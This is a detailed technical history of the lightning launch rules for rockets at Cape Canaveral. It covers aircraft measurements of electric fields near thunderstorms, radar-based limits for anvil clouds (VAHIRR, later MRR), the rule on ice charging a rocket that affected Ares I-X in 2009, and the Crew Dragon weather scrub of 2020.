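*On the Magnitude of the Electric Field near Thunderstorm-Associated Clouds* (Merceret, Ward and colleagues, 2008) describes 105 flights that a NASA Learjet with five field mills made near Kennedy Space Center between July 1990 and March 1992. In summer the crew skimmed the tops of growing cumulus clouds and approached the edges of mature storms. In winter they mainly studied layered clouds. The aircraft itself distorts the field, so the crew calibrated the mills by rolling and pitching the aircraft in fair weather, when the field is vertical and fairly well known, and then by flying past a calibrated mill on the ground.

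The researchers compared their readings with 3 kV/m, the figure that the Lightning Advisory Panel uses for a large rocket at an altitude of 10 km. Willett and colleagues explain how the panel arrived at it. In nine experiments with small wire-trailing rockets, lightning started when the wire spanned between 3.3 and 4.7 million volts. The panel took the lowest value and applied it to a Titan rocket with its plume, about 360 m long in all. Only half that length counts for a conductor in free flight:

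3,300,000 V / 180 m ≈ 18 kV/m at ground level.

Air at 10 km is about a third as dense as at sea level, which reduces the field needed to trigger lightning to 6 kV/m. The panel halved that to 3 kV/m for safety. If altitude makes little difference to triggering, as Bazelyan and others predicted in 2007, the 3 kV/m limit may be six times too strict, even for a Titan.

In cumulus clouds, the danger depended strongly on how high the radar echo reached:

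| Top of the 10 dBZ echo | Electric field |
|---|---|
| Below the 0 °C level | Never above 3 kV/m |
| Between the 0 °C and −10 °C levels | Mostly below 1 kV/m, but 3 to 5 kV/m in three fast-growing clouds near −10 °C |
| Above the −10 °C level | Stronger fields began to develop |
| Above the −20 °C level | Could exceed 50 kV/m at the cloud's edge, and some clouds produced lightning |

These results fit the later cumulus rule, which lets a rocket fly through a cloud whose top is between the +5 °C and −5 °C levels as long as the cloud is producing no precipitation and nearby field mills give low readings.

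The flights gave much less reason to let rockets pass closer to active storms. In 16 of 60 approaches, the electric field was high at the edge of the cloud. Around storms without lightning, it fell below 3 kV/m within 8 km, but around storms with lightning it could stay above that level out to 15 km. The cumulus rule keeps rockets 10 nautical miles (18.5 km) from the tallest clouds, only a little farther than these high fields extended. Merceret and colleagues concluded that such distances could be shortened little, if at all.

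### The anvil problem and the flights of 2000 and 2001

Anvils caused launch teams more trouble than the storms themselves because they cover much more sky and can last longer. The rules of the 1990s kept rockets out of any attached anvil that was not transparent, and out of a detached anvil if lightning had occurred in it or its parent storm within the past three hours. In early spring, a thin, probably harmless sheet of ice cloud blown in from storms over the eastern Gulf of Mexico could stop a launch at the Cape.

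In June 2000 and in 2001, researchers flew the University of North Dakota's Cessna Citation II jet into anvil and debris clouds. NASA said in a July 2000 release that the work could lead to fewer scrubbed launches (Spaceflight Now, *Airborne weather research may help odds of launching*, 2000). The National Reconnaissance Office, the US spy satellite agency, shared the cost. Willis, Bateman and colleagues (2002) counted 44 cases in 30 flights.

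*Electric fields, cloud microphysics, and reflectivity in anvils of Florida thunderstorms* (Dye, Bateman and colleagues, 2007) gives the fullest account of the anvil flights, with data from 79 passes through 29 anvils. The Citation carried six field mills that could measure electric fields from less than 1 V/m to 150 kV/m. Other instruments counted and photographed ice particles from a few thousandths of a millimetre to about 5 cm across. An icing detector detected no supercooled water, which the main charging process needs, in any of the anvils. Most of the anvils' charge must therefore have come from the parent storm.

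Two ground-based weather radars scanned the same clouds. Calibration problems had prevented the researchers from using radar quantitatively in the earlier flights, but this time they could compare the electric field at the aircraft with the radar echo around it.

The crew usually crossed an anvil close to the storm and then made further passes downwind to track how the field changed as the cloud aged. They rarely got permission to spiral up or down through the cloud because of heavy airline traffic, so nearly all the data come from level flight, mostly at 8 to 10 km. The readings were less accurate inside clouds, where ice charged the aircraft. Measurements of the vertical part of the field, which was usually the largest, were accurate to about 20 percent.

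On 13 June 2000, the Citation flew into the side of a large anvil while the storm was still producing lightning. For more than three minutes, or about 20 km, the electric field stayed fairly weak. Then it jumped from 3 to 20 kV/m in ten seconds, as the radar echo reached about 15 dBZ. The amount of ice had increased smoothly all the way in. Most anvils had a similar jump, usually where the echo reached 10 to 15 dBZ. By June 2001, the coordinators on the ground could often use the radar display to tell the crew where to expect it.

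Dye and colleagues think the charge was patchy because only part of a storm's core produces it, and only in bursts. The jumps were too far inside the cloud to have come from the aircraft crossing a screening layer, another explanation they considered.

### How fast an anvil loses its charge

A waiting time makes sense only if the field decays predictably. John Willett and James Dye, two members of the research team, estimated the longest this decay could take in an anvil that receives no new charge. Cosmic rays create ions in the cloud at a steady rate, and the field moves them so that they gradually reduce the charge. Ice slows this by capturing ions, so the larger its total cross-section, the longer the field lasts. While the field is strong, it falls by roughly the same number of volts per metre each minute, so a strong field takes much longer to disappear than a weak one.

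They calculated that a 50 kV/m field in the 13 June anvil would take at most five minutes to fall to nearly zero at the thin edge, and about an hour and a half in the dense part. Even the longer time is half the three-hour wait.

The best test of the model came on 24 June 2001, when the Citation flew from the tip of an anvil towards the storm. The air at the tip had left the storm earliest, so the flight gave a rough history of the field. The model predicted that the field would weaken away from the storm, falling from 37.5 to 12 kV/m over 28 km. The measured field fell below 1 kV/m within about 10 km. This faster decay does not contradict the model's prediction, which was an upper limit, but the model could not explain why the field fell so suddenly. Willett and colleagues also report that attempts to check the model by returning to the same patch of cloud were inconclusive, because the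 flights offered few clear cases.

In two long-lived anvils, the electric field often became stronger between aircraft passes through what seemed to be the same air, and the ice and sometimes the radar echo increased too. The researchers inferred that a weak updraft was feeding the anvil and that ice collisions were slowly generating new charge, perhaps where ice was melting. The strong fields lasted for tens of minutes and extended over tens of kilometres.

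The time since the last lightning is therefore a poor guide to whether an anvil is safe. A three-hour wait is far longer than necessary for the thin edge of a decaying anvil, but no fixed wait makes an anvil safe if it is still generating charge. Radar can at least show whether a cloud of any age still contains enough ice to hold a strong electric field.

### The field outside the cloud

The rules also kept rockets at a distance from anvils and debris clouds, often 5 nautical miles (9.3 km). To test whether that distance was necessary, Merceret and colleagues took the 18 anvils and 11 debris clouds in which the electric field had reached at least 3 kV/m and sorted the readings by distance from the cloud's edge. They left out weakly charged clouds because including them would have made the averages look safer.

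Even in the worst cases, the electric field fell below 3 kV/m before the aircraft left the cloud. Outside the cloud, the average field was below 1 kV/m right up to the edge. Fields were stronger inside debris clouds than inside anvils, but almost identical outside them.

The electric field outside the cloud also showed no clear trend with distance, even 12 km away. Willett and colleagues think it was probably a background field mostly unrelated to the particular cloud. If so, staying farther from the cloud adds almost no safety.

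These results differ greatly from those of the earlier flights, which showed that an active storm can produce a dangerous field 15 km away in clear air. The difference may arise because screening layers have time to form around old clouds, whereas growing clouds mix them in. But measurements from the Citation showed no such layers at the sides of anvils, so this explanation is uncertain. The rules can safely set different distances for old anvils and growing clouds only if forecasters can tell them apart.

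### How radar came to stand in for the field

The jump at 10 to 15 dBZ suggested that radar could identify safe anvils on launch day, when no aircraft would be inside them to measure the field. The researchers first averaged the reflectivity in a cube around the aircraft, 3 km on each side. When this average was below 5 dBZ, the field was nearly always below 3 kV/m, so a weak echo is good evidence that an anvil is safe. Many readings at 10 to 20 dBZ also came with weak fields, so a stronger echo does not establish that an anvil is dangerous.

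In a few dangerous exceptions, the aircraft measured a strong field in a weak echo, usually with a much stronger echo a couple of kilometres away. Charge in one part of a cloud creates a field in neighbouring parts, so the team enlarged the box to include the surroundings. They tried boxes 11 km and 21 km wide, both reaching from the freezing level to the top of the cloud. They started at the freezing level because layers of charge often form there. The two widths gave similar results, and the team chose the smaller box because it stayed closer to the flight path.

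An average still treats a thin anvil and a deep one alike if their echoes are equally strong. Deep anvils usually come from larger storms and are more likely to hold charge. The team therefore multiplied the average reflectivity by the average thickness, and called the result the volume-averaged, height-integrated radar reflectivity (VAHIRR):

VAHIRR = average reflectivity (dBZ) × average cloud thickness (km).

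The members disagreed about which radar echoes to include in the average. Some wanted to count everything down to −10 dBZ, because leaving out weak echoes biases the average. Others argued that very weak echoes would dilute the signal from charged regions. A comparison showed that a cutoff of 0 dBZ detected more of the strong electric fields with fewer false alarms. It also matched the rules' definition of a cloud's edge.

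The limit became 10 dBZ-km. *The Scientific Basis for a Radar-Based Lightning Launch Commit Criterion*, by Dye, Bateman and colleagues, gives two examples of anvils exactly at this limit, one 1 km thick with an average of 10 dBZ and one 2 km thick with an average of 5 dBZ.

For example, suppose an anvil fills the whole width of the box between 8 and 11 km, making it 3 km thick, and its average reflectivity is 3 dBZ. Its VAHIRR is 3 × 3 = 9 dBZ-km, and the rocket may fly through it if the other conditions are met. If the average reflectivity rises to 4 dBZ, the VAHIRR is 12 dBZ-km and the exception no longer applies. In the filtered anvil data, only one reading above 3 kV/m had a VAHIRR below 25 dBZ-km, so the limit left a good margin.

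An older result supports the same approach. In 1996 researchers reanalysed the winter flights of 1991 and 1992 through thick layered clouds, adding up the reflectivity in each column above the freezing level. When they averaged these sums over 5 nautical miles, electric fields above about 3 kV/m appeared only where the averaged sum exceeded roughly 50 dBZ. The VAHIRR team did not use this finding, and Willett and colleagues came across it only while preparing the 2010 *Rationales*.

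The panel thought the method was promising but did not trust the old radar's calibration enough to base an exception on it. This was expensive because the rule on thick cloud layers stopped so many safe launches. Under NASA's 2017 standard, a layer is exempt from the rule on radar evidence only if it has no echo of 0 dBZ or more within 5 nautical miles of the flight path.

### The chance of a dangerous field below the limit

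The launch range wanted no more than one lightning strike in 10,000 launches. A few dozen clouds were too small a sample to confirm a risk that low directly, so the analysts had to estimate how often the electric field would exceed values they had rarely or never measured.

Harry Koons, a panel member at the Aerospace Corporation, used extreme-value statistics, which describe only the largest readings in a set of data. He selected readings with a VAHIRR of about 10 dBZ-km, kept the strongest fields, and fitted a curve called the generalized Pareto distribution to them. The chance that one of these strong readings exceeds a field *x* is

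p = [1 + γ(x − μ)/σ]^(−1/γ),

where μ sets where the curve starts, σ how widely it spreads, and γ how slowly its tail dies away. Because he had kept only some of the readings, he then had to adjust for the share he had kept. He concluded that even the strongest field in a million samples would be below 3 kV/m, a hundred times better than the range required.

Koons died before he could write a full report, and his colleagues reconstructed the analysis from his presentations and their memory of discussions. They found an error in one of his definitions, but it rarely changed the calculated field by more than 1 percent. A bigger difficulty is that the method requires analysts to choose how many readings count as extreme.

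Two other members, Paul O'Brien and Richard Walterscheid, later extended the work to debris clouds. They had too few debris readings for Koons's method, so they fitted all the readings with a VAHIRR of up to 20 dBZ-km to a simpler curve, the Weibull distribution:

P(field > E) = exp[−(E/E₀)^c].

For anvils, E₀ was 913 V/m and *c* was 1.81. With *E* at 3,000 V/m, the ratio is about 3.3, its power is about 8.6, and the probability is about 0.0002. Readings taken ten seconds apart in one cloud are not independent, so the analysts also widened the uncertainty as if ten readings were worth only one. Their results, with both radars combined, were:

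| Cloud type and estimate | Above 3 kV/m | Above 4 kV/m | Above 5 kV/m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anvils, best estimate | 1 in 5,300 | 1 in 1.9 million | 1 in 2.4 billion |
| Anvils, upper bound | 1 in 265 | 1 in 5,400 | 1 in 159,000 |
| Debris clouds, best estimate | 1 in 8.3 million | 1 in 35 billion | 1 in 415 trillion |
| Debris clouds, upper bound | 1 in 2,600 | 1 in 54,000 | 1 in 1.2 million |

For anvils, the estimated chance of the field reaching 3 kV/m was above the target of 1 in 10,000. The panel responded that a field of 3 kV/m does not guarantee a strike, because that figure included a safety factor of two. The best estimate of the chance of reaching 4 kV/m was far below the target.

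The panel had a reasonable case for reinterpreting the safety margin, although it is uncomfortable to do so after a test has failed. Its estimate of the triggering field before the halving was 6 kV/m, and at 5 kV/m even the upper bound meets the target. The analysis also included clouds with up to twice the permitted VAHIRR. But the conclusion depends on the triggering field being at least about 5 kV/m, so it uses up most of the factor of two that was meant to cover errors in the physics.

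The very small probabilities are less reliable. For debris clouds, the estimated chance of a field exceeding 3 kV/m was about 1 in 1.7 million using one radar's data and 2 in 10²¹ using the other's. The radars observed largely the same clouds, so a difference of fourteen orders of magnitude shows how unstable the extrapolation is. Three strong readings from 28 June 2000 also lay well off the fitted curve. The analysts set them aside partly because their VAHIRR, about 15 dBZ-km, was above the rule's limit. The rule would have excluded these clouds, which is a good reason to keep it, but the readings also suggest that strong fields are more common just above the limit than the curve implies.

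### The changes of 2005 and 2009

VAHIRR entered the anvil rules in 2005, once NASA and the Air Force had approved it. A rocket could now fly through an anvil, attached or detached, if the VAHIRR was below 10 dBZ-km everywhere along its path. Dye, Krider and colleagues, in *Analysis of Proposed 2007-2008 Revisions to the Lightning Launch Commit Criteria*, list three further conditions:

- All of the cloud within 5 nautical miles of the flight path had to be colder than 0 °C.
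- The points where the team calculated VAHIRR had to be at least 20 km from active storm cores and recent lightning.
- Nothing could be weakening the radar signal in the box.

The temperature condition guards against charging where ice melts, which the researchers suspected had happened in the two long-lived anvils. The distance condition matches how they filtered their data. Their statistics don't cover the risk close to a storm or recent lightning, where fresh charge can arrive faster than the radar echo would indicate.

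In late 2006 the scientists proposed using VAHIRR for debris clouds as well and reducing the standoff distance for both cloud types from 5 to 3 nautical miles (5.5 km). One of their arguments for the shorter distance was purely logical. A VAHIRR box centred more than 3 nautical miles outside a cloud contains none of its echo. If a rocket may fly through an anvil with a VAHIRR of just under 10, flying where the value is zero must be safer still.

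Some panel members were not convinced. One weakness of the argument is that it works only if other rules have already excluded active storms. The flights near such storms had shown that a rocket can be in danger there without any radar echo around it.

The scientists therefore also fitted curves to the readings outside the clouds, and estimated that even 600 m from the edge, the chance of a field above 3 kV/m was less than one in 100 million. Data from 29 clouds cannot really establish odds that low. More convincingly, the 74 readings taken between 6 and 12 km away never exceeded about 1 kV/m, and there was no sign of an increase closer in. Willett and colleagues thought less than 1 km might be acceptable, but the rules kept the distance at 3 nautical miles.

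*The 2009 update to the Lightning Launch Commit Criteria* (McNamara, Roeder and Merceret, 2010) describes substantial changes to the rules for anvils and debris clouds. It also states that the lightning rules might by then have been the leading weather cause of delays and scrubs at the Cape, so the research had not solved the problem of lost launch opportunities.

The same work made one part of the rules stricter. The researchers had ignored boxes in which less than 5 percent of the volume returned an echo, because an average based on only a few echoes can be unstable. For the final rule, the panel raised this minimum to 10 percent. The revision also excluded any box that extended into the unscanned cone above the radar. A launch team that could not meet these conditions could not use the exception and had to wait or keep its distance as before.

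### A simpler measure replaces VAHIRR

On 20 August 2014 the panel recommended replacing VAHIRR with the maximum radar reflectivity (MRR), the largest single value in the box. NASA's 2017 standard set the limit at below 7.5 dBZ. The box, nearly the same as before, extends 5.5 km north, south, east and west of each point on the flight path, and from the freezing level up to 20 km.

The panel returned to the measurements from 2000 and 2001 to choose a limit. It fitted Weibull curves to the fields at different values of MRR and compared the risk at each possible limit with the launch opportunities it would allow. It also checked two candidate limits against the old VAHIRR limit and examined a 9 dBZ rule in detail. The standard's limit is 7.5 dBZ, which is 1.5 dB lower. That difference is slightly larger than the calibration error of about 1 dB that Willett and colleagues expect of a well-maintained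 radar.

MRR is much easier to use than VAHIRR. To find the VAHIRR, a team had to average hundreds of values, measure the cloud's thickness throughout the box, and multiply the two. The 2010 edition of the *Rationales* needed a separate set of interim instructions for it. To find the MRR, a team looks for the highest value. If the team cannot determine that accurately, it may use the highest reflectivity at any altitude within 7.5 km, which radar displays commonly show.

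Neither measure is always the stricter one. Consider two anvils:

| Anvil | VAHIRR (limit 10 dBZ-km) | MRR (limit 7.5 dBZ) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 km thick, 5 dBZ throughout | 15, too high | 5, acceptable |
| 2 km thick, nine-tenths at 3 dBZ and one-tenth at 15 dBZ | 8.4, acceptable | 15, too high |

MRR ignores cloud thickness, which VAHIRR was invented to account for, but it cannot average away a small patch of stronger echo. That seems a good trade, because the sudden jumps in the electric field that the Citation measured occurred where the echo reached 10 to 15 dBZ, and a limit of 7.5 dBZ keeps the rocket away from such places.

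### What the measurements cannot cover

The anvil data come from Florida storms, mostly in May and June, so the reflectivity limits are less certain at other launch sites. Willett and colleagues add that researchers have not studied debris clouds adequately in most places.

The measurements also provide little information about what lies above and below an anvil, because the aircraft could rarely climb or descend through one. The distances outside the cloud are strictly horizontal, which is less of a problem for a rocket climbing past a cloud than for a spacecraft returning to land.

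Radar errors are a more immediate concern, because many of them make a cloud look safer than it is. Heavy rain on the dome that protects the antenna absorbs part of the signal. At 100 mm of rain per hour, a radar with a 5 cm wavelength and an ordinary dome coating loses about 9.5 dB, so a cloud of 16 dBZ would appear below 7 dBZ and pass the test. A 10 cm radar with a water-repellent coating loses only about 1 dB. The 2017 standard therefore forbids teams from using readings that rain or a wet dome has significantly weakened. The beam also spreads with distance, so a patch of cloud half a kilometre across can appear about 8 dB too weak at 100 km.

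The radar can also put a cloud at the wrong height. Fifty kilometres from one common type of radar, the two highest beams are more than 2 km apart, and the gap can hide the top of a cloud. A layer of warm air above cooler air can also bend the beam towards the ground. During two Delta rocket countdowns at the Cape, this made cloud tops appear 2 to 4 km higher than aircraft found them. Such an error could make a cloud seem entirely above the freezing level when part of it was below it.

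## Ares I-X in 2009: a rule that depends on how the rocket is built

The research flights loosened some rules by showing that certain clouds were less dangerous than people had feared. The rule on triboelectrification, or charging by ice particles, instead exempts a rocket if its builder has made it safe or proved that it already is. For more than a decade, nearly every rocket at Cape Canaveral had qualified for this exemption, but Ares I-X had not when NASA tried to launch it in October 2009.

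### How ice charges a rocket

When an ice crystal hits a rocket's skin and bounces off, it leaves a charge on the rocket, usually negative, and carries away the opposite charge. Liquid drops do this much less effectively. Willett and colleagues report that the process can raise an aircraft's voltage to tens or hundreds of kilovolts.

On a continuous metal skin, the charge spreads out and leaks into the air as corona from the vehicle's extremities, which produces radio noise. On an insulating surface, such as foam or a plastic antenna cover, the charge stays in place until it flashes across the surface, and one square inch of untreated material can be enough for this to happen. If two metal panels are poorly connected, one can reach a higher voltage than the other until a spark jumps between them. These discharges are tiny compared with lightning, but they can send electrical pulses into navigation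 or communication equipment.

The main worry for the test rocket Ares I-X, according to NASA's launch-week blog post *Liftoff!* (2009), was that corona around the rocket could interfere with the data it sent to the ground and with the range safety officer's command to destroy it. The rule therefore protected people on the ground as well as the flight.

The rule forbids a launch if the rocket would fly through any part of a cloud at −10 °C or colder while moving at 910 m/s or less. The temperature limit is there because clouds that are warmer than −10 °C throughout contain few ice crystals. The speed limit is there because a faster collision melts the crystal completely, and charging then stops. A rough calculation supports the number. At 910 m/s, each kilogram of ice hits with an energy of

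½ × 910² ≈ 414,000 joules.

Melting a kilogram of ice takes about 334,000 joules, and first warming it to the melting point takes about 2,000 joules per degree. If all the energy of the impact went into the crystal, it would be just enough to melt ice that started at −40 °C. Some must go into the rocket's skin, so the boundary can't be exact, but Willett and colleagues say that laboratory experiments and supersonic flights support it.

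Unlike most of the cloud rules, this one covers transparent clouds, because thin cirrus also contains ice crystals. It does not cover rain, even though an instrumented Titan rocket charged to about −100 kV while passing through rain and later reached only about 10 kV.

### Two ways to be exempt

A builder can qualify by treating the rocket's surface. Under NASA's 2023 standard, which keeps the limits that applied in 2009, every surface that ice can hit must have a resistivity below 10⁹ ohms per square. Every conductor on the surface must also be bonded, or electrically connected, to the vehicle with a resistance below 10⁵ ohms.

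"Ohms per square" looks like a misprint, but there is no missing unit of area. The resistance of a thin sheet of length *L* and width *W* is

R = ρ × L/W,

where ρ is its surface resistivity. For a square, *L* and *W* are equal and cancel, so a small square and a large one have the same resistance. The limit ensures that charge can drain along the surface instead of building up. The bonding limit does the same for metal parts. If ice delivered a current of one milliampere to a panel, which would be a lot, a connection of 10⁵ ohms would hold the panel's voltage to 100 V, too little for a spark to jump through air.

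The builder has to put a conductive coating on exposed foam, plastic and other insulators and connect the coating to the structure. This adds weight, and it is much easier to plan for at the design stage than to do on a finished rocket.

The other way is to show by test or analysis that any discharges on the surface would not harm the rocket or its spacecraft. The surface may then exceed the resistivity limit, but the builder has to know how much charge the ice would deposit, where sparks would occur and how they would affect the electronics.

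NASA's electrostatics laboratory at Kennedy Space Center attempted part of such a proof in 2010 for Ares I, the rocket Ares I-X was meant to prepare for. In *Electrostatic Evaluation of the ARES I FTS Antenna Materials*, Hogue and Calle (2010) tested the housing of the antenna that would receive the destruct command. Its materials had surface resistivities of 2.4 to 37 trillion ohms per square, thousands of times the limit or more, so the housing could not qualify as treated.

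The researchers assumed that ice could charge the outside to 100 kV. They applied voltage to a metal plate on the housing, and about 6 percent of it appeared on the antenna inside, which implied 6 kV in flight. When they put 6 kV on the antenna in a vacuum chamber, it sparked repeatedly. The sparks caused only superficial damage, and their radio frequencies would not have interfered with the antenna's normal operation.

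That is encouraging, but the 100 kV figure came from an aluminium patch on the nose of a fighter jet that the Air Force flew through ice clouds in 1970. Nobody had measured how ice would charge the actual housing. Despite a good deal of laboratory work on this one antenna, Hogue and Calle therefore called their results preliminary and strongly advised an experiment to measure that charging.

### How Ares I-X came to need the rule

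Ares I-X was an uncrewed, $445 million test of a modified Shuttle booster with a dummy upper stage and capsule on top. NASA designed and flew it in about three years. *The Impact of Triboelectrification on the Ares I-X Launch* explains how the project overlooked static charge. Kathy Winters, the launch weather officer, wrote the paper with two NASA engineers, Roberts and McGrath.

The Shuttle met the coating and bonding limits, so in 1988 its managers removed the triboelectrification rule from their list. In January 2009 the Ares I-X team began writing its own list, using the Shuttle's as a starting point. By then the rocket's designers had long been working without a requirement to prevent static charging.

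The team had warnings. Specialists discussed triboelectrification at a project meeting on lightning in July 2008, according to slides that Winters, Roberts and colleagues presented under the same title. In January 2009 the launch range told the team to include the rule unless someone treated or tested the vehicle. NASA engineers then studied how often high cloud would stop a launch between April and June, and found that the rule would add at most 4.5 percentage points to the chance of a violation. Based on that finding, the team accepted the rule and left the rocket as it was. This was reasonable for a spring launch, but the flight then slipped to October, which the study did not cover.

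The forecast began to look bad only in the week before launch. Two days before launch, *Static electricity rule threatens on-time liftoff* (Covault, 2009) put the chance of good weather at 40 percent and called the rule a new constraint, though it was new only to people used to the Shuttle.

NASA's engineers now hurried to find out whether the rocket qualified for an exemption. They had bonded its parts well enough to withstand even a direct lightning strike on the pad, but some materials on the outside exceeded the resistivity limit. The only remaining way to qualify was by analysis, which they had not finished by launch day.

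### Two mornings of thin cloud

The launch window on 27 October ran from 8 a.m. to noon. Clark (2009) followed the countdown minute by minute in *Mission Status Center*. The weather met the rule at 9:29 a.m., but workers had just spent several minutes freeing a stuck cover from a sensor at the rocket's tip, and a cargo ship then strayed into the danger area offshore. The countdown resumed at 9:45 but stopped with 2 minutes 39 seconds left because the weather aircraft had found cloud moving over the pad.

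The team set more than a dozen launch times that morning before scrubbing at 11:21. Winters and colleagues call this the first Florida scrub in over a decade due to the triboelectrification rule. That is fair, but the rule was not the only cause. At 11:11 the weather met every rule, and a minute later a gust at the pad exceeded the 20-knot wind limit. Without the ship and the stuck cover, the rocket might well have flown earlier that morning.

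Overnight a thunderstorm produced 154 lightning strikes within 5 miles (8 km) of the pad, according to Spaceflight Now (2009). The nearest was about 700 yards (640 m) away, so engineers had to retest the rocket's systems. They found no damage. The storm had caused two departures from requirements, which managers waived. They did not waive the triboelectrification rule, although the only cloud overhead for much of the morning was a transparent layer of cirrus.

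Two astronauts in a T-38 jet searched for a gap in the clouds. They had to fly carefully because an aircraft's condensation trail contains ice and can violate the rule if it drifts into the flight path. At 10:30 controllers were still discussing whether the rocket qualified for an exemption. The weather met the rule at 11:21, and Ares I-X lifted off nine minutes later. The launch test director had told the team, "I know we're slicing this extremely thin." Cameras and the aircraft confirmed that the rocket missed the clouds.

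Afterwards, mission manager Bob Ess said that analysis had shown the vehicle was not sensitive to static, but that NASA had not had it certified with the range, according to Universe Today's *What's Next for the Ares Rocket?* Winters and colleagues describe the analysis as only nearly complete on 28 October, when engineers put it aside to work on the countdown. The rocket may have been safe to fly through cirrus, and waiting delayed the launch by one day. But accepting an unfinished analysis during a countdown would have repeated the mistake of 1987, when a launch team treated missing evidence as a sign of safety.

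### Avoiding the hazard or withstanding it

Avoiding a hazard takes little work from the builder, but every launch team then has to find and track it, which is possible only if the hazard is visible. Static charge isn't always tied to weather. The first Europa II, a European rocket launched from French Guiana, exploded 150 seconds into its flight after interference of a few volts upset its guidance system. A commission of inquiry concluded that the rocket's engines had probably charged it in clear air, and that sparks had then jumped between unbonded parts inside the nose. No cloud rule could have prevented that failure, so Winters and colleagues want builders to deal with static charge in every new design.

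They also want launch teams to keep the rule on the list for exempt rockets and mark it as satisfied. When the Shuttle programme deleted the rule, it removed the reminder that the exemption depended on the Shuttle's surface. The shorter list then carried over to the next rocket, which lacked the surface that had justified the exemption.

NASA had also tried to build the Shuttle to withstand lightning. It decided against changing Apollo's hardware in 1970, but in 1973 it issued a lightning design standard for the Shuttle. Managers waived so many of the standard's requirements that it became a historical document, according to McCollum, Jones and Mack in *NASA Manned Launch Vehicle Lightning Protection Development*. Some waivers were hard to avoid, such as the one for the external tank's insulating foam, which engineers could not certify because lightning could knock it off. Others were granted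 to save money and time. The solid boosters could probably have met the requirements for induced voltages, but the programme chose not to test them. With several parts vulnerable, improving the rest would not have made the whole vehicle safe, so NASA relied on the launch rules.

For Constellation, the programme that included Ares I, NASA wanted rockets that could fly in 95 percent of weather conditions. McCollum and colleagues thought that avoiding lightning was unworkable under that requirement. Nearly 5 percent of launches at the Cape had once been scrubbed because of the lightning rules alone, which would have used up almost all of the 5 percent allowed for bad weather of every kind.

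Their plan borrowed heavily from aircraft standards. Ares I would have a conductive skin thick enough to survive a strike, with low-resistance joints to keep the current mostly on the outside. Engineers would keep openings in the skin small and run shielded cables close to the structure. They would test the electronics at twice the voltage of the expected electrical pulse, a margin of 6 decibels. The government cancelled Constellation before Ares I flew, so nobody found out whether the design would have met the 95 percent goal.

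Ares I-X also shows that a rocket protected against one electrical hazard can still be exposed to another. Its bonding could handle a lightning strike on the pad, but its insulating surfaces could still collect static. The Shuttle, by contrast, was exempt from the static rule but vulnerable to lightning.

US commercial launch regulations, as reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Lightning hazard mitigation*, now require an operator either to set launch rules that reduce the risk of lightning or to use a vehicle designed to protect its safety-critical systems from a strike.

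### Do the rules suit small suborbital rockets?

Suborbital craft, which reach space briefly without going into orbit, are mostly much smaller than the rockets the panel wrote its rules for. In a 2010 study for the FAA, Walterscheid and colleagues asked whether the same rules made sense for these craft. They defined four representative vehicles because companies would not always share their designs. One took off from a runway on jet engines and lit its rockets in the air, another was dropped from a carrier aircraft, a third took off from a runway on rocket power, and the last took off and landed vertically. None had protection against lightning, so all had to avoid it.

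The study covered four inland spaceports, in New Mexico, Oklahoma, West Texas and the Mojave Desert in California. Lightning occurred within about 40 km of the New Mexico site in almost 7 percent of all hours, and in 55 percent of hours around 5 p.m. in July. The Oklahoma site peaked at 21 percent, around 7 p.m. in August. Mojave had little lightning in any season.

To estimate the risk of triggered lightning, the researchers estimated how often clouds at each site would violate each rule. They combined this with how often the field in such a cloud would be strong enough for each vehicle to trigger lightning. This is a better basis for a rule than cloud type alone, because it takes the vehicle into account. But the field measurements came from the Learjet flights in Florida, and clouds over a desert may charge differently. The researchers also concluded that the conducting exhaust was much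 longer than 30 m, so an earlier 2006 study may have underestimated the risk for these vehicles.

For small vehicles, they proposed looser rules only for small and moderate cumulus clouds, and only after a statistical analysis designed for rare events. Even then, a launch team would need evidence that the clouds were unlikely to grow. That condition is sensible because the Florida flights found strong electric fields in fast-growing clouds.

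For sites without good weather radar or field mills, the study suggested an index that the FAA already used to warn pilots about icing. Supercooled water causes ice to build up on aircraft and also helps charge clouds, and high values of the index matched areas of natural lightning well. Researchers had not yet tested the index against strong electric fields in clouds that produce no lightning, which are the clouds most likely to surprise a launch team.

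## The 2023 standard and the Crew Dragon scrub of May 2020

On 27 May 2020 the lightning rules stopped a far more prominent launch than Ares I-X. NASA astronauts Robert Behnken and Douglas Hurley were waiting in a Crew Dragon capsule on top of a Falcon 9 rocket at Kennedy Space Center. SpaceX, which built both, had never launched people before, and no astronauts had left for orbit from the United States in nearly nine years. President Trump and Vice President Pence had come to watch. SpaceX scrubbed the launch at 4:16 p.m., 17 minutes before the planned liftoff.

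### Ten minutes short

According to NASA (2020), rain, cumulus clouds, attached anvil clouds, lightning and field mill readings had all violated the launch criteria at times that day. Near the end, forecasters were still waiting for three violations to clear, which *So Close, But No Cigar* (2020) lists as natural lightning, field mill readings and an attached anvil. News reports differ on which mattered most, though any one was enough to stop the launch. FOX6's *Weather could affect SpaceX's second attempt to launch Saturday* blamed the anvil, while IPS News' *The Air Force weather team that keeps canceling your rocket launches* described the field mill rule as one of the biggest obstacles.

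The weather was improving, and officials said they would have been "go" with ten more minutes, CBS News reported. But the rocket had to leave when the Earth's rotation brought the pad under the orbit of the International Space Station, so SpaceX could not wait. The Falcon 9 is also poorly suited to delays, because SpaceX loads very cold, dense propellants in the last 35 minutes, and they warm up if the countdown stops.

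Weather officials told SpaceX's launch director, Mike Taylor, that there was not enough time for conditions to improve, and SpaceX decided to scrub the launch. NASA's administrator, Jim Bridenstine, supported the decision. Two days later, he explained that the rocket had not been in a lightning storm, but the launch could have triggered lightning. "In fact, the rocket itself could become a lightning bolt," he said, according to GeekWire.

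People had asked Bridenstine beforehand whether the important guests would put pressure on the team, much as newspapers had asked about President Nixon's presence at the launch of Apollo 12. After the scrub, SpaceNews reported, he said, "If we are not ready to go, we simply do not go." The written rules made that easier to say. The weather officer for Atlas-Centaur 67 had answered "I'm go if you are" in 1987, but the 2020 weather team could name the rules that the launch would violate and estimate when the violations would end.

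Nobody can tell whether lightning would have hit the Falcon 9 if it had launched at 4:33. The rules have wide margins, so the rocket might well have flown safely.

The scrub does not appear to have led NASA to review the lightning rules. NASA held another launch readiness review before the second attempt, but NASA (2020) described its focus as the technical readiness of the rocket, the spacecraft and the ground systems. There was little reason to question the rules after one scrub. SpaceX launched the astronauts three days later, when the forecast had given a 50 percent chance of acceptable weather. Bridenstine pointed out that repeated attempts tire the crew and the ground teams, which adds some risk.

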